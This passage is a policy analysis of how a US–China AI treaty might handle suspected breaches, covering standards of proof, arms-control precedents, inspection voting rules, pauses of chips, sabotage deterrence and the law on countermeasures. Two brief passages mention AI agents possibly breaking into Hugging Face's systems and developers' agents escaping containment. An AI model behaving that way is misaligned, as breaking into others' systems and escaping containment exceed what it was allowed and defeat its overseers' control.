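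None of these standards is expressed as a number, and the court has not always explained which one it is using. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards in the court's decisions. Under one, a side's evidence is enough if the other side doesn't rebut it. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* concludes that the standard for self-defence was unclear again after a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda. In the earlier example of 200 data centres, two independent alarms raised the chance of a violation to 86.5%. That would satisfy a judge who only asked whether a violation was more likely than not, but it would hardly satisfy one who wanted conclusive proof.

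### Accusations by degree

Governments usually judge each other's compliance without a court, and the United States has tried two ways of stating how sure it is of its findings. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress findings on seven issues (Reagan Library, 1984). Their wording ranged from "is violating" through "almost certainly" and "probably" to "likely". Later evidence allows a rough check on three of the findings.

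| Wording in 1984 | Alleged violation | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Is violating | Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Union did have a secret weapons programme, though the yellow rain evidence was mostly wrong |
| Almost certainly | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The Soviet government admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal |
| Likely | 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests | The tests were consistent with the limit |

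The charge that proved false had the weakest wording, so the adverbs did give some indication of how reliable the charges were, but three cases are too few to show much more. The political effects matched the degrees of confidence less closely. The treaty on nuclear tests stayed unratified for years on the basis of a violation judged "likely".

American reports now use a simpler scale. The U.S. Department of State calls something a "violation" if the government has decided that a state broke a binding agreement, and a "compliance concern" if it has reason to suspect this but "factual or legal uncertainty remains". The second label lets the government avoid announcing a violation that is only likely. But it covers everything from a mild suspicion to a near certainty, and readers can't tell from it whether the doubt is about the facts or the law. An AI body should separate these two kinds of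 doubt, because inspectors can help with the facts and only negotiators can settle what the rule means.

A concern can also last almost indefinitely. The 2025 report found that the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024. It still recorded continuing American concern about past nuclear work, and referred readers to reports from 2011 and 2012 for details. Burma could do more to address the concern, but without a procedure for closing cases, an innocent party stays under suspicion for as long as the accuser likes.

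The US State Department writes the compliance reports in which the United States accuses other countries of breaches, and some of the findings are in secret annexes. The department needs the agreement of the director of national intelligence and consults the defence and energy departments. This is a real check on any one official's eagerness to accuse, but all the officials work for the same president. One edition found the United States in full compliance with its own obligations. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, by the Federation of American Scientists, criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence for its charges.

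### One threshold or several?

Separate thresholds would let a party ask a question on slight evidence, inspect on somewhat more, make a finding of breach only on strong evidence, and punish only after a finding. The expected-cost rule described earlier supports this, because a mistaken question does far less harm than a mistaken sanction. Separate thresholds would also let a party look for a violation without alleging one.

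According to Podvig and Woolf, American arms control negotiators wanted to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond, and accepted that they might miss lesser ones for a while. If a violation can't do much harm quickly, the parties can wait for strong proof. They have less time to wait if a training run could produce a decisive model in four months.

There are good objections to using several thresholds. A guilty party could use every step to delay. It could also study the threshold for inspection and stay just below it, as in the example of many small gaps. A rival could ask questions on weak evidence to learn secrets unrelated to any breach, and reporters may treat the start of an inspection as proof that something is wrong.

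A single threshold would probably be worse than a separate one for each step. If it were high, inspectors could not visit a site until they had the evidence the visit was meant to provide. If it were low, a reading that is false nine times out of ten could lead to sanctions. The delays in a stepped process are also easier to fix than either of these problems. The treaty could give each step a deadline, after which the process moves on unless the accused has supplied the requested records. Random inspections of sites under no suspicion would make a visit less newsworthy and make it harder for a violator to know what had prompted one.

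One possible set of thresholds looks like this:

| Step | Evidence needed | If the evidence stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One unexplained reading | The accused must answer by a deadline |
| Inspection | A reading that the answer does not explain | The visit goes ahead |
| Finding of breach | Clear proof that the accused has been able to answer | No finding, but checks continue for a fixed time |
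| Suspension of the treaty | A finding that an essential limit was broken | The limits stay in force |

A temporary pause of the suspect work is reversible, so it would need the same standard of proof as an inspection. A government convinced that its rival was months from superintelligence would still resent having to clear the last two steps, and no standard of proof can resolve that disagreement about what is at stake.

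### Iraq and the demand to prove a negative

In the Oil Platforms case, the accuser bore the burden of proof, but in 2002 and 2003 the Security Council in effect placed it on Iraq.

After the Gulf War, the Council had ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq hid part of its arsenal, then secretly destroyed much of it in 1991 without inspectors or adequate records. Until 1995 it also denied having had a biological weapons programme, and by then nobody had reason to trust its statements.

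In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq already in material breach and gave it a final chance to comply. Iraq had to provide a complete declaration of its weapons programs and cooperate fully with inspectors. That December it submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which repeated its claim that it had no weapons of mass destruction left.

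Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, reported that Iraq had not accounted for large quantities of material. One Iraqi document suggested that Iraq's earlier figures left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. Blix told the Council in February that nobody should conclude from this that the weapons existed, although they might. He said Iraq should either hand them over or supply credible evidence that they didn't exist. But Iraq had destroyed some of the evidence along with the weapons.

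Governments that favoured war assumed the missing material was hidden. Iraq's record made this a reasonable first guess, but it was a mistake to hold on to it as the inspections continued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government was 90% sure Iraq had weapons and thought inspectors had a 70% chance of finding some if they existed. After inspectors found none, it should have been 73% sure. If it instead thought Iraq hid weapons so well that inspectors had only a 10% chance, it should still have been 89% sure. A clean inspection can therefore do almost nothing to clear a party with a reputation for hiding things.

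The inspectors made more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 Blix asked for several more months, but the United States and its allies invaded on the 20th. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found only old leftover chemical weapons, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared ones in 1991. In 2005 a US presidential commission criticised intelligence analysts for in effect requiring proof that Iraq had no weapons.

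Iraq had made its own position worse. The regime feared that inspectors would expose its security services, as described earlier, and it also wanted its enemy Iran to think it might still have weapons. It could not reassure the United States without also reassuring Iran. An AI power might have the same problem if it wanted one rival to believe it was complying and another to fear what it had in reserve.

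The case for asking the inspected party to do much of the proving is still strong, because it has the records, the staff and access to the site, and the accuser usually has none of these. If doubt always favoured the accused, a party in breach could protect itself by destroying its records. South Africa's experience shows that such a burden can be fair. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them in secret and announced this in 1993. International inspectors could check its account because it gave them wide access and the operating records of its enrichment plants.

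The difference between the two cases suggests splitting the burden of proof. The inspected party should have to produce the records the treaty required it to keep, and lose something if it can't, such as part of next quarter's training allowance. The accuser should still have to prove that a forbidden run took place. Iraq failed to account for its weapons, and under this rule it would have been guilty of that without anyone having to conclude that it still had them.

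For AI, splitting the burden of proof between accuser and accused would work better for registered chips, whose hours of use a developer can account for, than for secret sites. A government can't prove that it has no hidden data centre, so the accuser would have to say where to look.

Resolution 1441 also left open who would decide what the Security Council's finding of breach allowed. It warned of "serious consequences", but France, Russia and China thought the use of force needed another vote, while the United States and Britain argued that it did not.

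### What happens if the votes are not there

International bodies differ in how many members must vote yes, and also in what happens when too few do.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote to stop it within twelve hours. The accuser and the accused have no vote. The accused can still protect some secrets by covering equipment or negotiating over which rooms inspectors enter.

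The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reverses the default by requiring yes votes from 30 of the 51 members of its council before an inspection can start, so 22 members can block one by abstaining. The 30-vote threshold was a late concession to China, which had wanted more than a simple majority. Once an inspection has started, it continues past its first 25 days unless a majority votes to end it.

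Suppose 20 members of a 51-seat council want an inspection, 10 oppose it and 21 abstain. The inspection would fail under the nuclear-test rule, which requires 30 votes in favor, but go ahead under the chemical-weapons rule, which requires 39 votes to stop it. Many governments would rather abstain than offend a great power, so how a rule treats abstentions may matter more than the exact majority it requires.

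The 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting yes or no. On 12 June 2025 it did so for Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. If the board had required the same proportion of its members to vote yes as the nuclear-test treaty does, the resolution would have needed 21 votes and failed.

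The board's finding concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, and it authorised no punishment. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day after the vote. Israel had surely planned the attack well before then, so the vote can't have been the cause, but the timing let Iran accuse the agency of helping to bring it about. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who lost access.

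The board has not always been consistent either. In 2004 it expressed serious concern that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, but made no formal finding of non-compliance. South Korea had disclosed the experiments itself and cooperated, which is a reasonable ground for leniency, but its alliance with the United States may also have influenced the board.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the most unusual rule, known as snapback. The Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious failure to carry it out, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

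The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members replied that a country that had left could no longer use it, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025. That September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and another to delay their return for six months each got only four votes, and the sanctions came back at the end of the month. Although the rule had removed the power to block the decision, Iran, Russia and China called it legally void and could still ignore it.

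| Rule | Who can block action? | How could someone abuse it? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons challenge inspection | 31 of 41 council members | A rival could seek access to innocent secrets | No requests in its first 28 years |
| Nuclear-test inspection | 22 of 51 members, by not voting yes | A bloc could protect an ally | Never, as the treaty is not in force |
| Nuclear agency's finding | As many no votes as yes votes | A majority could treat friends and rivals differently | About seven findings, against six countries |
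| Iran snapback | Nobody, if one permanent member supports it | One party could end the bargain on a pretext | Disputed attempt in 2020, used in 2025 |

The chemical-weapons rule looks the most favourable to inspection as written, but no state has used it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states don't request challenge inspections when a violator has a powerful patron. For an AI treaty, they propose that an unusual computing reading automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation.

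This would remove politics from the first step, and would suit the many alarms that turn out to be false. It also makes it very important where the trigger is set. At the error rates in the earlier example, 24 of about 26 automatic inspections a year would be at innocent sites. That is tolerable if each inspection is a short visit, but not if it is a week-long search of a company's most secret project.

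### An agreement with only two parties

None of these voting rules transfers easily to an agreement between the United States and China alone, because a council of two can only agree or deadlock. Four arrangements might work instead.

The simplest decision rule is consensus, which the American and Soviet consultative commissions used, and both governments in an AI agreement might well accept it. It protects an innocent party from a formal finding but never clears it, and it lets a guilty party block any finding forever. Adding neutral members doesn't help if each side chooses an equal number of them. After the Korean War, a commission of Swedes, Swiss, Poles and Czechoslovaks supervised part of the armistice, and each side had chosen two of the four countries. The commission split along the same lines as the war, and inspections stopped within three years.

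A second possibility is to let neutral experts decide technical questions. The best precedent is the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which lets India or Pakistan take certain engineering disputes to a neutral expert, whom the World Bank appoints if the two can't agree on one. In 2005 Pakistan used this procedure to challenge India's design for the Baglihar dam. The expert, a Swiss engineer, accepted parts of each side's case in 2007, and both governments complied. But they later disagreed over whether another dispute should go to an expert or a court, and in 2025 India suspended its participation in the treaty after a terrorist attack.

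Using neutral experts would be unusual in a deal between rivals. In a database of 33 arms-control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties supplied the inspectors in 95% of the bilateral cases. Neutral experts who know frontier AI may also be hard to find, since many work for the companies under inspection or want to.

The parties could instead each appoint members to a panel and let an outsider chair it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes a conciliation panel of this kind. Each side names one of its own nationals and one non-national, and these four choose a fifth member as chair. If they can't agree, the UN secretary-general chooses the chair.

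A majority can then always reach a decision, though it may be less reliable than the panel's size suggests. If five independent experts would each judge a case correctly 80% of the time, their majority would be right about 94% of the time. But if the four party appointees always vote for their own side, the chair decides alone and the figure falls back to 80%. The accused will also know to put pressure on the chair. From 1954 a commission of India, Canada and Poland, chaired by India, supervised the peace agreement in Vietnam. In 1962 India and Canada agreed, over Poland's dissent, on a report that found both North and South Vietnam had broken the agreement, but the war continued.

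The fourth arrangement separates the technical finding from the political one. Experts would answer a narrow question, such as whether a group of chips had done more than 10²⁴ operations of undeclared work, and say how confident they were. The two governments would then decide whether the finding amounted to a breach, how serious it was and what to do. This seems the best choice for AI, because each government would keep control over its response and neither could easily deny the facts.

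Politics could still affect the technical stage. The experts' answer could depend on the utilisation they assume, so the governments would have to agree on a method before any dispute arose. A phrase like "unaccounted for" can sound like an accusation, as Blix found. The finding would be harder to misuse if the experts gave a range of probabilities and listed the innocent explanations they could not rule out. The two governments might also ignore a finding against either of them if they both wanted the agreement to survive, much as they did with the RS-24 missile. Publishing the technical finding would make ignoring it more awkward, but it would also make it harder for the accused government to correct the problem quietly. A sensible compromise would be to give that government a few weeks to correct the problem before publication.

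Whichever arrangement the parties choose, they should appoint the people who will decide in advance. The panel in the Vienna Convention can take four months to assemble, and the Baglihar case took about two years. The Iran deal was faster, allowing roughly five weeks for its internal dispute procedure, which could include a three-member advisory board with an independent member. A standing panel with access to the sites and a method prepared in advance could probably match that, unless one government refused to let it in. For that case, the treaty would need to attach a consequence to refusal that took effect without another vote.

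## How would an AI agreement handle a suspected breach?

The United States and China have no standing panel to judge a dispute between them over AI. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has said what it would do if it suspected the other of breaking a promise. Researchers have written more detailed procedures, but these depend on limits that no government has accepted.

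### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House then announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and said the two countries had agreed to establish a channel for incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China also confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

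Neither government has published much about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. This was still unclear on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

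The summit in Shenzhen two days later seems to have changed little. Bessent had said beforehand that the talks would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Trump told NBC that the leaders "didn't get into the definition" of their minimum guardrails, BigGo Finance reported, and Bessent's account in AsiaOne did not mention the channel. As of early December 2026, the channel has no publicly known staff, alert threshold or role in checking compliance.

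People often suggest the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up such centres in 1987, and the centres still pass arms-control notifications between Washington and Moscow around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees some merit in the idea, because agreeing on short standard messages would force both governments to think through technical questions in advance. However, nuclear notifications describe a government's own actions, whereas private companies build frontier AI and governments may learn of an incident only if the company reports it. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in to find evidence that its own agents might be responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, American officials could hardly have explained the attack before then.

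Those four days would be a long time in a military crisis. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe incidents, such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, that would leave a government minutes to decide whether the other side was behind them. A channel also works only if somebody answers it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. (China said the balloon was a weather airship that had blown off course.)

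Using the same channel for incidents and suspected breaches could discourage people from reporting incidents. If a treaty required developers to contain their agents, a developer who warned that some had escaped would also be providing evidence of a breach. The parties could agree that an alert never proves a breach by itself, and that sending one promptly counts in the sender's favour. A party that suspected a breach could still investigate the incident by other means.

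The channel might not last, either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the end of an earlier US–China AI dialogue, which met in Geneva in 2024, partly to how the governments staffed it. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a more durable structure, with a coordinating group and subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. It also includes consultation and review after an incident, the closest these plans come to the Cold War's consultative commissions. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) put their main advice in the title of *Before the first AI crisis*, which says that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

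The most recent joint research, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, is about checking compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn policy goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Its abstract doesn't mention a procedure for suspected breaches. Precise claims would still help in handling a suspected breach, since they leave less room for arguments about what a rule means.

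### A ladder of responses

Baker and colleagues propose a graduated response to ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, then opens a focused investigation, then uses more intrusive checks. If doubt remains, the parties can use precautionary pauses and partial penalties.

The earlier example of 10,000 chips shows how this might work. The developer had honestly run its chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days, but the verifier assumed 50% and concluded that 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations were missing. Asked for clarification, the developer says its chips were slow. A focused investigation would test only that explanation, perhaps by rerunning a few declared jobs on the same machines. If the chips run at 40% again, the gap disappears and the case can close.

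Suppose instead that the sample runs at 46%. About 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations are still unexplained, nearly five times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The developer might have chosen an unusually fast sample by accident, or might have hidden a training run. More intrusive checks then make sense, such as interviews with the engineers or sensors on the power supply. They are better than rerunning more samples because the same mistake about utilisation would not affect an interview.

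A ladder lets the parties do something useful without first agreeing on guilt, because its lower steps mostly gather evidence. But the verifier should be able to skip a step when the evidence is strong or time is short.

Partial penalties, such as 30% of the full punishment for a party that is 30% likely to have cheated, are harder to justify than the other steps. As with the alarm limits compared earlier, mild penalties on weak evidence would harm innocent parties more than severe penalties that required clear proof.

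A partial penalty makes more sense when it punishes something inspectors can prove, such as a failure to keep required records. Nobody would have to estimate the probability of a secret run, and honest developers could avoid the penalty.

### A treaty with deadlines

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for some of these steps. Under Articles X to XII, a party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to offer clarification. If the dispute leads to a challenge inspection, the inspected party has 24 hours to grant access. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year per party.

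The cap of 20 inspections protects companies from a rival that wants to see their secrets. In the earlier example, 200 data centres produce about 26 alarms a year, so the cap would be too low if every alarm led to an inspection. If the verifier first checked each alarm by an independent method, only about two cases a year would need an inspection. The cap would then be more than enough, unless a violator staged harmless anomalies to use it up.

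The more serious problem is that the United States or China could block an inspection of itself when under suspicion. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement and decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues argue that the small membership reflects who leads in AI and keeps the agreement flexible. But it also means the procedure would work best against every other country, even though the main reason for the agreement is that the two leading powers don't trust each other.

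One remedy is to reverse the rule, so that an inspection goes ahead unless both members agree to stop it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a similar rule to set up dispute panels, so no government can block one alone. Under this rule, the United States could inspect China whenever it chose, and the yearly cap would become the main protection against abuse. The council would still need both members' agreement for other decisions, such as appointing inspectors, and a government that wanted to avoid inspection might refuse to appoint any. The United States similarly stopped the WTO's appeals court from working in 2019 by blocking new judges.

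### Less than three days to the limit

Even if nobody obstructs the procedure, it may be too slow. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so they would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in about 2.9 days.

The table is based on the generous assumptions that the verifier complains the moment the forbidden run starts and that inspectors get permission to visit as soon as the clarification deadline passes.

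| Time since the run started | What happens | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | Deadline to acknowledge the complaint | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.9 days | The run reaches the limit | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 days | Deadline to clarify | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 days | Deadline to admit inspectors | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

A developer that used every hour of the timetable could train a model at twice the permitted scale before an inspector arrived. If the verifier needed a week to notice the run, the developer would have exceeded twice the limit before anyone complained. Shorter deadlines wouldn't solve this for larger clusters, because 100,000 such chips would reach the limit in about seven hours.

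This is less alarming than it sounds, because the limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a public Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The cluster would need almost 12 days to match that, so a violator caught on the sixth day would have used about half as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 did. The comparison becomes less reassuring as better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

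Much also depends on whether the site is registered. The draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A secret cluster of 10,000 would be over 600 times the permitted size, so it would break the agreement whatever it was computing. An accuser would only have to show that the chips were there, which is far easier than proving what they did. The 24-hour rule would still matter because the owner might try to move the chips, though moving 10,000 of them in a day would be difficult.

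The presence of chips at a registered site is not evidence of cheating, and a forbidden run could begin there at any time. But inspectors would already have continuing physical access, so they would not need to wait six days to look, provided the treaty let them act on what they saw. The six-day timetable is therefore best suited to suspicions about hidden sites and to slower disputes over records. Registered sites need some rule for the first hours after a suspected breach.

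### Pause, watch or wait

That rule could require the inspectors to stop the chips, watch them more closely or leave them alone until the developer has explained itself. Any of these choices can be wrong, but if the developer is innocent, some cause much greater losses than others.

Stopping all 10,000 chips in the same cluster for the six days from complaint to inspection would cost about $2.9 million, at $2 an hour for each chip. Sending ten extra inspectors for those six days might cost $120,000, if each costs $2,000 a day. The last two columns use the earlier rule on expected costs to show how much harm a real violation would have to do to make each response worthwhile, first after a single alarm, when the chance of a violation is about 7%, and then after two independent alarms, when it is 86.5%.

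| Response | Cost if the suspicion is false | If the suspicion is true | Harm that justifies it after one alarm | After two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | The run passes the limit | – | – |
| Extra monitoring | $120,000 | Inspectors may see the run in time to stop it | $1.5 million | $19,000 |
| Full pause | $2.9 million | The run stops | $36 million | $450,000 |

These costs leave out the secrets that extra inspectors could see and the customers that a company serving the public might lose during a pause. Waiting is also harmful if the suspicion is true, partly because it gives the violator time to delete records. Still, extra monitoring looks like the best first response to most suspicions at registered sites. A pause seems right after a second independent alarm, or when the developer misses a deadline or won't let inspectors see the machines.

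The forbidden run takes about 700,000 chip-hours to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same price, that costs $1.4 million, half what an innocent developer would lose from the pause. A fine based on the cost of computing would therefore be too small to deter violators. The parties would have to base penalties on what the model was worth to the violator, or take away something harder to buy, such as future permission to train.

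A pause could cover only the chips in doubt. If those are a fifth of the cluster, pausing them for six days costs about $580,000. Inspectors could also let the owner keep working but divide the cluster into ten groups that can't exchange data. Each group of 1,000 chips would then need 29 days to reach the limit, which leaves inspectors time to ask questions. This works only if the groups are truly separate, because the division would barely slow a developer that could combine their results.

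Compensation would make a pause easier to accept. Both governments could contribute to a fund that repays developers whose explanation proves true. The fund should probably pay a little less than the market price, because otherwise a company with idle chips could profit by looking suspicious.

Money doesn't make up for time lost to a competitor, though. A government could make weak accusations mainly to slow the other side's laboratories. The treaty could discourage this by making the accuser pause an equal number of its own chips until the inspectors report. That sacrifice would also make an accusation more believable. But the rule would deter some honest complaints, especially from countries with few chips, so it would suit a treaty between the United States and China better than one with many members.

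Someone must be able to order the pause. If it requires the council's consensus, the accused can block it, and if one government can order it alone, that government can easily misuse it against others. Letting on-site inspectors order a pause of a few days, under conditions written in advance, would avoid both problems. The inspectors would have to give their reasons, and the pause would end automatically unless a second check supported the suspicion.

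### Force on "credible evidence"

Article XII of the draft allows much more drastic responses. If there is "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, a party may take "protective actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The draft treats these as a last resort, normally after sanctions and similar measures, but makes an exception for emergencies.

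Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could end in human extinction, so it's understandable that they want a way to stop a government that ignores every inspection. An agreement with no threat behind it might also fail to deter such a government. The weakness is the standard of proof, because evidence can be credible and still leave the question open, as the ambiguous readings described earlier do. A party that acted alone would also judge for itself whether its evidence was credible.

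States are most likely to use force against suspected secret sites, where the evidence is weakest. Inspectors at registered sites can usually switch the chips off, so a strike there is unnecessary. A suspected secret site has no inspectors, and an intelligence service may have to infer what the building contains from its power lines and deliveries. A strike might also destroy the evidence that would have shown whether it was a mistake.

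The United States has acted on ambiguous evidence before. In August 1998 it destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. The main public evidence was a soil sample that, according to American officials, contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. Later tests commissioned by the factory's owner found no trace of it, and in 1999 the United States released the owner's frozen assets rather than defend the freeze in court. It opposed a UN inquiry and never withdrew the accusation. Sudan could do little to retaliate, but a nuclear power could do more if its data centre were destroyed by mistake.

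A treaty could reduce this danger by allowing force only on the basis of facts that others can check. For example, it might permit a strike only when a state had refused an inspection for a fixed number of days and independent experts agreed that the site held a large group of undeclared chips. An innocent government could avoid the strike by admitting inspectors. But Iraq's experience shows that a government with nothing forbidden to hide may still obstruct them, so even this rule could lead to an attack on an innocent party.

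### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not they sign a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

One argument starts from the fear that one state's AI could give it lasting control over the others. Rivals would rather sabotage such a project than let it finish, and AI projects are easy to sabotage. A rival could begin with spying, then secretly spoil a training run, hack a data centre's power or cooling systems, and finally attack the building itself. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start such a project.

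The threat works only if governments can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's project without revealing its secrets. They also want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people.

Critics doubt that this is enough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that intelligence services could miss a real breakthrough or mistake harmless work for one, and that the second mistake could provoke an unjustified attack. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, because nuclear deterrence threatens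 retaliation after an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the feared event, while the attacker is still guessing. Even David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal would need clearer and earlier red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that large AI projects are hard to hide from a capable intelligence service because they need conspicuous buildings and many employees, and their computer security is often poor. They add that states have deterred each other before without perfectly clear red lines, and can make them clearer by talking. They consider the alternatives worse, since a treaty without a threat behind it may not hold.

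The reply is more convincing about finding projects than about understanding them. The red line that Hendrycks and colleagues care about most is AI that improves itself with little human help. METR's evaluators had unusually good access to Anthropic and still could not agree on how much AI had sped up the company's research. A foreign spy who stole all the same data would presumably have the same difficulty. The large laboratories are all automating their research, so the signs of a dangerous project would also appear at rival laboratories.

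Distrust makes this more dangerous. A suspicious government can be 90% sure of a breach after one alarm even when most alarms are false (see the earlier arithmetic on base rates). If it attacked after every alarm, it would nearly always hit a site that had not broken the agreement.

Sabotage also creates new false alarms. If one government secretly slows a rival's chips from 50% to 40% utilisation, the rival's records will have the same gap as those of a developer hiding a training run, and inspectors might accuse the victim. A government might also mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent rival. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, exploited this uncertainty by making the machines fail in ways that could pass for bad parts or poor maintenance.

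Parties to a treaty would therefore benefit from banning sabotage of one another's monitored sites, even if they still threatened to sabotage secret ones. The ban would be hard to enforce, but each government would have a reason to comply because it wants its rival's instruments at those sites to give accurate readings.

### What an accuser may lawfully do

International law also limits how a state can respond to a suspected breach, and the limits depend heavily on whether the suspicion is correct. A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as breaking a treaty obligation, that becomes lawful when done in response to another state's illegal act. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its rules on state responsibility.

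The response must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. It must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the violation does. The accuser normally has to ask the other state to comply first, then give notice and offer to negotiate, but it may act at once if delay would destroy its rights. That exception could matter for a training run that reaches the limit in three days.

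A countermeasure has no legal basis if there was no violation, even if the state honestly believed there was one. According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures acts "at its peril" if its view of the facts or the law proves wrong. A government that stopped admitting inspectors because of a false alarm would itself be in breach and might owe compensation.

A state can be right about a violation and still respond unlawfully. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube. But it also ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by diverting most of the river for its own use in response, because the diversion was out of proportion to the injury.

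The law is strictest about force. Article 50 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility bars countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Many lawyers accept that a state may act before an imminent attack, but a training run is several steps away from an attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to prevent a future bomb, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

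| Response to a suspected breach | Lawful if the suspicion is true? | Lawful if it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips, if no agreement requires the sale | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding data that the treaty requires | Probably, after notice | No |
| Temporarily disabling computers from abroad | Disputed | No |
| Bombing a data centre | Very unlikely | No |

Lawyers call the first kind of response retorsion, meaning an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. It is the safest response to doubtful evidence because it is lawful whether or not the accusation is true. The United States tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit without having to prove a violation. Such measures can still harm an innocent country and provoke it to respond in kind.

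Under Article XII, the parties consent in advance to the use of force, as a way around the legal limits on it. This probably wouldn't work even between members, because the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties and states can't agree to set aside the basic ban on aggression. It couldn't bind a country that never joined. Advance consent has been used to justify an invasion before. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to protect the constitution of Cyprus. Turkey relied on this when it invaded in 1974, and the lawfulness of the invasion is still disputed.

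Milder measures avoid this difficulty. If a treaty says that chips must stop for three days after two independent alarms, stopping them just carries out the treaty. The accuser does not need to prove a breach, and it does nothing illegal if the alarm turns out to be false. The parties can also agree in advance who pays. A government that wants to respond quickly to uncertain evidence therefore has a strong legal reason to negotiate the pause before any breach is suspected.
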